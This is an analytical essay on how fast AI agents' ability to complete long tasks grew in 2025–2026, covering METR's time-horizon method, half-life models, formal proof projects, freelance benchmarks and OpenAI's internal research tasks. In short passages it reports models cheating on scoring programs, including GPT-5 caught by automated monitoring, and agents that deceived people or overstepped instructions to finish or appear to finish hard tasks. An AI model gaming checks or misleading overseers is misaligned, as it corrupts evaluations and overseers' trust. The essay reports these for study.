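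## How fast the length of completed tasks grew, 2025–2026

Claude finished Pokémon in May 2026 after more than a year of attempts, but one game isn't enough to measure how fast agents in general were getting better at long tasks. The best-known estimate comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed describing each model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent.

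### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. The shortest tasks take seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Tasks include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a program to sort data into categories. Every task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

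METR then gives a model the same instructions, connects it to software that lets it use a computer, and runs it six times on each task. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR summarizes the decline with a logistic curve. In the formula below, p is the model's chance of success and t is the number of minutes the task takes a human. METR chooses a and b to fit the model's results.

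ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

At 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = a / b. At 80%, the left side is ln(4), about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = (a − 1.386) / b.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Getting from 25 minutes to 137 takes about 2.45 doublings, so b is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.57. The odds of success were four to one on a 25-minute task and fell by a little over 40 percent each time the length doubled.

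The time horizon uses the time a task takes a person to express how difficult the task is. It does not measure how long a model can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write code in one go and have less to look up.

This makes the horizon an imperfect measure of persistence. Two tasks may both count as four-hour tasks because they take a person that long, but one may be a long series of dependent steps while the other includes three hours of learning an unfamiliar tool. A model that already knows the tool can skip those three hours.

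METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and whoever makes the next repair has to remember what has already failed. The adding task that Sinha and colleagues used was the test that best isolated persistence, but it wouldn't count as very long by METR's standard, because several people could add parts of the list and combine their totals.

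### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. METR thought progress might have sped up in 2024, but had few models from that period to base this on. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

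In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. News reports and forecasts then cited a doubling time of about four months instead of the original seven, but the new figure covers a shorter period. For the whole period since 2019, METR still found a doubling time of 196 days, the same as with the old tasks. For models released from 2023 onward it was 131 days, down from 165 with the old tasks, and from 2024 onward it was 89 days, down from 109. So about half of the drop from seven months to four came from leaving out the slower years before 2023, and the rest came mainly from the new tasks.

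METR updated the trend again on November 20, 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which the models were weaker.

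*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a response to the January figures, attributed the faster pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow back to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large share of developers' computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown, though a trend fitted over several years would be late to reveal one.

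The table lists estimates for individual models. All come from the January revision except the last, for Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher whose January forecast already looked too low.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
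| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper end of the last interval is more than twelve times the lower end. It is this wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and a test can't locate a model's limit precisely without enough tasks that the model can't do. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

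A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend improvement, and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in the difficult tasks, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which results to aim for.

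### A half-life for agents

A time horizon summarizes how success declines with length but doesn't explain the decline. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested an explanation simple enough to check. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

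p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding of errors per step, with minutes in place of steps. One number now determines the whole curve, so the 50% horizon predicts the 80% horizon:

t = h × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.322 × h

If GPT-5's chance of failing were constant for each minute of a task, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would predict an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes (0.322 × 137). METR found an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than its performance on longer ones would suggest.

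The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. In an invented example, half of all tasks suit the model well, with a half-life of 1,370 minutes (about 23 hours), and the other half suit it badly, with a half-life of 35 minutes. Within each task, the chance of failing per minute is constant.

| Human time | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average | One half-life of 137 minutes |
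|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 99% | 61% | 80% | 88% |
| 137 minutes | 93% | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 78% | 0% | 39% | 9% |

The averages reproduce both of METR's figures for GPT-5. On 25-minute tasks, the harder ones lower the average below what a single half-life predicts. On eight-hour tasks, the model fails all the harder ones but still completes most of the easier ones, so the average is much higher than a single half-life predicts. The logistic curve through METR's two figures gives about 26 percent at eight hours, which is between the average and the single half-life's prediction.

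METR's records show that tasks vary in this way. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

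The size of the GPT-5 mismatch is less certain. By METR's figures, GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18 percent of its 50% horizon, while Ord's model predicts 32 percent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted a steeper curve to METR's original data, which would raise the ratio to about 29 percent and remove most of the mismatch. In March 2026 METR corrected a modeling error that had affected its measurements, but I haven't found anyone who has repeated this comparison since.

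 The evidence from repeated runs is firmer, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, concluding from curves fitted by other analysts that agents' failure rates "systematically decline" as a task goes on. Zhao showed that the curves can't establish this. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is in METR's figures for GPT-5, a logistic curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Ord had noted the underlying problem in a footnote to his first paper. As tasks get longer, the ones a model still completes are increasingly the ones that suit it, which looks like a falling risk even if the risk within each task is constant.

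Zhao used repeated runs to examine how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk per minute is constant, a model is as likely to complete a task twice as to complete a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the risk rises as the work goes on, two successes at the shorter task are more likely, because each attempt starts afresh. In METR's original data, the median leading model was about as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task 1.3 times as long. This suggests that the risk rises, which would fit the adding task, where errors led to more errors.

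The result is fragile, though. In METR's newer data, it held for most of the leading models, but when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, it held for none of the ten. It also depends on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the pattern is real, the reason may be that difficulty for a model grows faster than human time does.

The choice of curve makes little difference to rough comparisons between models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential decay and METR's logistic curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and both curves ranked the models in much the same order. The curves give very different horizons at high reliability. For a 99% chance of success, Ord's model gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two minutes, while the logistic curve gives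 about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How far to trust the figures

The data are weakest for long tasks. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks that METR expected to take eight hours or more, but people had completed and timed only five of them. METR estimated the times for the rest. It acknowledged the problem and said it was working on more long tasks, some of which were included in the November update.

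Even the measured times depend on the workers' incentives and background knowledge. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays its contractors $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else, which shortens the times. But the contractors lack background knowledge for each task, so METR thinks they probably take longer than a professional doing similar work in a familiar job. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

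*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the errors changed with task length, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

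A model can also pass a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. This would especially inflate estimates of persistence, because the model skips the long part. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that automated monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating many times. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those runs and change scores if needed. In January 2026 it also revised or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. The measured horizons could still be too long if newer models cheat in subtler ways that reviewers miss.

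The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. The January changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57 percent. METR had also switched to new testing software, but running the same tasks on the old and new software gave mostly similar results. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Nearly all of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring about the method but also shows how wide those intervals were.

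In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, they instead fitted a flexible curve that could rise steeply in some places and gently in others. It outperformed the standard method on all 12 of their measures when predicting results for groups of related tasks left out of the fitting.

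Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is less of a reason to doubt the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon to Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon, since both are above the flat range.

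Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published trend. METR may therefore have been tracking general ability at these tasks as much as their length. They add that longer tasks could contain other flat or steep stretches. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no available scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

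### Persistence, knowledge and skill

METR connected its trend with persistence from the start. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, METR wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. The paper attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

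The horizon figures can't be used to distinguish between these causes. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon in the table grew about twelvefold. In Ord's model, that means the chance of failing per minute fell to about a twelfth. An agent could achieve this by making a twelfth as many mistakes, by making just as many but repairing eleven out of twelve, or by knowing enough to avoid most of the steps where mistakes used to happen. Only the second would be an improvement in error recovery, but all three would produce the same horizon.

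Repeated runs suggest that persistence is only part of the explanation. On most tasks, an agent got the same result every time. If agents failed mainly through random slips during long work, the same agent would often succeed on one run and fail on the next. Much of the growth in horizons must therefore come from models learning to do tasks they used to fail every time, in many cases probably because they lacked a skill or a piece of knowledge. But a lack of persistence can also cause consistent failure. Opus 4.6 spent months on the same boulder puzzles in Pokémon, partly because it deleted a note it needed.

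Still, the longest tasks require some persistence, however much a model knows. An agent debugging a complex system has to remember what it has tried, notice when a repair hasn't worked and keep going until the system runs. An agent that behaved like the early vending machine operators would rarely finish such a task. The rise in task length from minutes to many hours is good evidence that agents became much better at this in software work, though it doesn't measure how fast persistence alone improved.

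The growth METR measured on its original tasks is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because those tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. These properties also make such tasks suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR has found similar growth rates in several other fields, but with very different horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real research work inside AI companies are far shorter. This pattern fits the view that agents lacked persistence because they lacked suitable training, but it doesn't rule out the evolutionary explanation, which predicts that such training will carry over poorly to unfamiliar work.

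To measure persistence directly, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't allow. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on progressively longer portions of one task and planting errors along the way. Sinha and colleagues did much of this with addition, but a software project would show whether agents also recover from mistakes that are harder to see.

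## What long tasks still defeated models in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, under one researcher, took 11 days to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check.

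In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of these groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry in mathematics. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days. It exposed errors in the published arguments, mostly minor.

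Human experts had been much slower. In 2012 Georges Gonthier's team finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one step in the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's original proof fills 255 pages, and the project took six years. However, the team had to write much of the underlying algebra itself, and later projects could start from better libraries.

So agents could finish some very long work by late 2026. Much of the reason lies in how a proof checker changes the task.

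### What a proof checker does for an agent

Someone writing a proof in a language such as Lean can state an intermediate result, mark its proof as missing, and continue as though the result were true. An agent can work on the missing proof as a separate task, for which it needs only the statement and the earlier results it may use. The checker accepts or rejects each attempt and identifies the line that failed.

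A checker removes most of the damage from compounding errors. Suppose a proof needs 10,000 intermediate results, and each attempt at one has a 90 percent chance of being right. Without a checker, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9^10,000, effectively zero. With a checker, the agents repeat only the failed attempts, so they need about 10,000 / 0.9, or 11,100, attempts on average. If only one attempt in ten were right, they would need about 100,000, which is a lot of computation but possible. This calculation assumes that the agents can prove every result. A single result that no agent could prove would stop the project, as the boulder puzzles stopped Opus 4.6 in Pokémon.

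A checker also handles several parts of persistence. The project's files show which proofs are still missing, so no agent has to remember how far the work has got. Claude once deleted its notes on a cave because it wrongly believed it had already got through. An agent can't make the same kind of mistake about a proof for long if the checker keeps a list of which results are proved. When an agent fails to prove a result, a new one can try without reading the earlier attempts, which avoids self-conditioning.

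Mathematicians had already worked out both proofs, which gave the agents a detailed plan that a checker couldn't have supplied. A person also has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line. The classification needs a definition of every group on its list, including 26 that belong to no larger family, and a mistake in any definition would change the theorem.

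By METR's standard the work was shorter than it looks, because dozens of agents could do separate parts at once. But a formal proof doesn't divide completely, because when a published argument turns out to be wrong, someone has to repair it and then fix whatever depended on it. The two projects are good evidence that a team of agents with a checker can persist, but weaker evidence about a single agent without a checker.

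Software projects show much the same pattern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents completing work that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to check. Its examples are rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and making code faster. In MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI, agents could recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks, using a different programming language and without seeing the original code. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler in February 2026, which would take people many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

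METR found that the same agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. When a task was hard, they also routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish it, or to look as if they had. A formal proof leaves much less room for this, because the checker rejects a proof that only looks finished.

### Judgment without a checker

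METR's *Research Update* (2025) pointed out that software can't easily judge the quality of a program's documentation, because documentation is ordinary prose. Developers were training models on tasks that software could score, so METR expected models to do better on those tasks than on others, and tests built from such tasks to overestimate how useful the models were.

Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report describes two of the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

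The philosophy task is especially informative because it requires little persistence. A model can read and score an argument in a few steps, without knowing how a particular company works, so a model that fails has probably misjudged the argument. But software can't confirm that an argument is good, so people set the standard, and a model could lose points for disagreeing with them when they are wrong.

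Designing an evaluation takes longer, and failure is harder to interpret. The designer has to think of something worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat, and guess what other researchers would find useful. A model could fail because it has poor judgment, or because it doesn't know which evaluations METR already has and why earlier ones disappointed.

Models were improving at evaluation design. According to the same account, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

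Models continued to improve at work that software can check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did so well at a task based on training a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges decide whether each agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus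 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Date of result | Agent | Projects at a professional's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is a large gain in 13 months on work that software can't score. It counts against the idea that models improve only on tasks that software can check, though some of the gain could come from skills that developers did train with automatic checks, such as writing code and handling files.

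Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. Missing context should be less of a problem on these projects than inside a company, because the agent gets a written brief and the files that the freelancer worked from. The score doesn't show whether the agent stopped halfway, misread the brief or handed in poor finished work, all of which happened with agents in 2025.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

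In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

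Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported how agents did on the tasks that researchers had given them. In October they completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. An agent can fail at many of these tasks and still be able to do some three-day ones, because the September definition covers only well-defined tasks and sets no success rate, while researchers hand over whatever they need done.

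Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers.

The agents' 79 percent on monitoring suggests that staying on task is not their main obstacle. If it were, monitoring should be one of their weaker areas, because a training run can last for weeks and whoever watches it has to keep looking for trouble long after the work becomes dull. The figure may overstate their ability, since a healthy run needs little intervention and produces a steady stream of measurements. But the vending machine agents of early 2025, most of which did less as the days went on, would have monitored a run poorly.

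Researchers at OpenAI used agents heavily despite the failures. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A failed attempt does little harm if the researcher can quickly recognize it and try again, which means the researcher does part of the checking.

### Naam's comparison

The day after METR's November update, Naam used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that well-known charts of AI progress were badly misleading. He compared how long the tasks were that agents completed inside the two companies with the length that benchmarks implied, using an 80 percent success rate for both.

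METR hadn't measured every model in the comparison, so Naam relied on estimates that start from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Analysts can convert a model's index score into a METR time horizon by looking at models that have both. Naam also used AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 that forecast very rapid progress. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the horizon inside each company.

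| Source of the estimate | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index, same model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027, original scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Capabilities index, leading edge on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and the same calculation gives about 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He blames benchmarks weighted toward tasks that software can mark right or wrong, which leave out much of the mess of real work.

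In an addendum, Naam answers three objections from critics, one of which is that the capabilities index may be the wrong measure. Converting a general score into hours is an extrapolation, and METR distrusts even its direct measurements above 16 hours. But a gap remains without the index. GPT-5's directly measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, about twice the internal figure for the agents OpenAI was using more than a year later, which were surely better.

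Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, which gives this some support. Such a lead would explain why the ratios in the table's last row are about four times as high as those in the first, since the last row compares OpenAI and Google with the best models from any company. It can't explain the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with an estimate for the same model.

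Evidence from inside Anthropic doesn't settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI doing research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also doesn't contradict Naam's figures, because a company's agents could speed up its research a good deal while failing at half of what they try.

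The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR builds its tasks so that a capable person can finish them, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't in the code, or to make an idea work that can't. Even a small share of such requests greatly shortens an 80 percent horizon. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 0.80 / 0.85, or 94 percent, of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which is odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If success declines with length as it did for GPT-5, a 25-minute horizon would shrink to less than five minutes. With about 19 percent impossible, the horizon would be 33 times shorter, which is Naam's whole ratio for OpenAI. At 20 percent, an agent would have to complete every task that can be done to reach 80 percent.

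Naam's ratios are therefore a poor guide to how much less capable agents are at real work. But impossible tasks can't explain everything. If 19 percent of tasks were impossible at every length, and this accounted for the whole ratio, the same assumptions would predict success on about 72 percent of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI reported 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how people time the tasks. In METR's 2025 paper on time horizons, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, a task rated at three hours could count as 15 hours or more on METR's scale. Some of what Naam measured would then be the advantage of knowing those systems, which a human newcomer would also lack.

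### Walking and hammering

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) starts from how engineers train robots and offers a general explanation for why models do so well at some work and so modestly at the rest.

The company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation, collecting what it described as years of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without further adjustment. The method worked much less well when researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail by trial and error, and the hand learned to grip the hammer awkwardly. To explain the difference, Lee quotes Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot and says that when a robot walks, "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer shifts and slips in the hand, and if the simulation gets the forces involved slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique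 that fails with a real hammer. Robotics researchers call this difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

Lee argues that chess, programming and mathematics resemble walking, because developers can generate as much realistic practice as they can afford. A practice game of chess follows the same rules as a real one, and a practice program runs just as a commercial one does. A proof that Lean accepts will probably satisfy mathematicians too. Most office jobs resemble hammering, because they involve clients, colleagues and a world that reacts to what the worker does. Lee therefore doubts that AI will badly disrupt many other professions in 2027 or 2028.

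This is a more precise version of the view that agents lack persistence because they lack suitable training. It explains why dozens of agents could formalize a 15,000-page proof, but no agent could design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use. Nobody can simulate how METR's researchers will react to a new design, or find out quickly whether a year's work on it will be worthwhile.

The explanation fits OpenAI's results less well. Serving code is still code, so it should be like walking, but models succeeded at it much less often than at monitoring. Lee could answer that serving code has to work with live traffic, thousands of chips and other teams' software, which training exercises don't reproduce well. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any failure could be explained afterwards by saying the task was hard to simulate.

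An automatic check doesn't guarantee fast progress. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a version of WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning programs without outside tools and software can score the results, though it had only about a year of earlier results to compare. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their recent training on this kind of work. Perhaps a checker lets developers train a skill, but they still have to choose to do it.

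The Remote Labor Index is harder for Lee to explain. Freelance projects involve clients' tastes and expectations, which are hard to simulate, yet agents' scores rose from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in little more than a year. But an agent does each project from a fixed brief and doesn't have to handle a client who changes their mind. These results suggest that models can apply much of what they learn from checkable work to work that only people can judge, as long as the task doesn't change partway through.

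### Persistence, judgment or context

The evidence supports a mixture of causes, with simple failure to stay on task playing a smaller part than it did in early 2025.

OpenAI's own figures are the best reason to think that some tasks are too hard for its agents almost regardless of length. Under Toby Ord's half-life model, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes means a half-life of about 37 minutes (12 / 0.322), so the agents would complete only about 4 percent of three-hour tasks. They actually completed 46 percent of the tasks in that range. Agents that fail at one in five short tasks but succeed at nearly half of those fifteen times as long can't be failing mainly because errors pile up over time. The 12 minutes is a rough estimate, but it would have to be several times too low to change this conclusion.

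Missing context probably explains why models failed at many of those tasks. Newman had already blamed it for much of AI's trouble with office work, and it would explain why models had such a low success rate on code that depends on a company's own systems. It can't explain the philosophy scores, because the model has the whole argument in front of it. Poor judgment is the most likely cause there, on a task where the model gets no feedback when it goes wrong.

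Judgment and persistence also overlap, because recovering from an error requires noticing it first. In a formal proof, the checker finds each mistake and the agent only has to repair it. An agent designing an evaluation has to notice for itself that the idea is dull or easy to cheat on, and it may carry on for days if it doesn't. Such an agent would look persistent but lack the ability to notice its own mistakes, which the proof projects barely tested.

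Researchers could separate the causes by taking tasks that agents fail and changing one condition at a time. The table shows how the success rate should change if each cause acted alone.

| Change to the task | Agent loses track of long work | Agent judges poorly without feedback | Agent lacks context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split it into short pieces, with the same information | Rises | Little change | Little change |
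| Add a reliable check after each step | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| Add the team's documents and messages, and a colleague to ask | Little change | Little change | Rises |

Such a trial needs people for comparison. An experienced employee should attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed, to find out how many are impossible. A skilled newcomer should attempt the same tasks with only the information the agent had. If the newcomer fails as often as the agent, the agent's main problem is that it is new to the job, which developers could address with better records and memory. If the newcomer succeeds, the problem is the agent's judgment, skill or persistence.

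The formalization projects could provide the cleanest test of error recovery. Researchers could give agents the same kind of proof, with the same plan and library, but run the checker only once a day, then once a week. Agents that can find their own mistakes should slow down only a little. Agents that rely on the checker will build each day's work on the previous day's errors and have to discard most of it.

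## What forecasters can infer from the paradox's record

Until someone runs trials like these, forecasters have to judge persistence partly by how earlier difficulties turned out. Moravec's paradox is the best-known summary of those difficulties. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox is "neither true nor useful".

Narayanan mainly complains that nobody had tested the paradox. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then comparing the two. The result would depend on which tasks were in the sample. AI researchers like to discuss tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as playing soccer, because these are good tests of progress. They also like to discuss tasks that machines find easy and people find hard, such as searching the web, because these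 make useful products. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Anyone who leaves out these last two kinds of task will conclude that what is hard for people is easy for machines.

### How the sample decides the answer

An invented example shows how much the sample matters. Suppose researchers discuss 100 tasks:

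| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 10 | 40 |
| Hard for people | 40 | 10 |

The correlation between human and machine difficulty runs from −1, when they are exactly opposed, to 1, when they match. For these tasks it is:

(10 × 10 − 40 × 40) / (50 × 50) = −0.6

Now add 90 neglected tasks that are easy for both and 90 that are hard for both:

(100 × 100 − 40 × 40) / (140 × 140) = 0.43

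The correlation has changed sign, though no person or machine has become better or worse at anything.

The lack of a complete list of tasks is a problem for Narayanan's conclusion as well as for the paradox, because a critic can always add more trivial ones. The example therefore shows that a correlation across all tasks means very little, but it doesn't show that the paradox is false. Moravec compared two particular groups of abilities and said which one machines had acquired first, and tic-tac-toe and stock prices have no bearing on that comparison.

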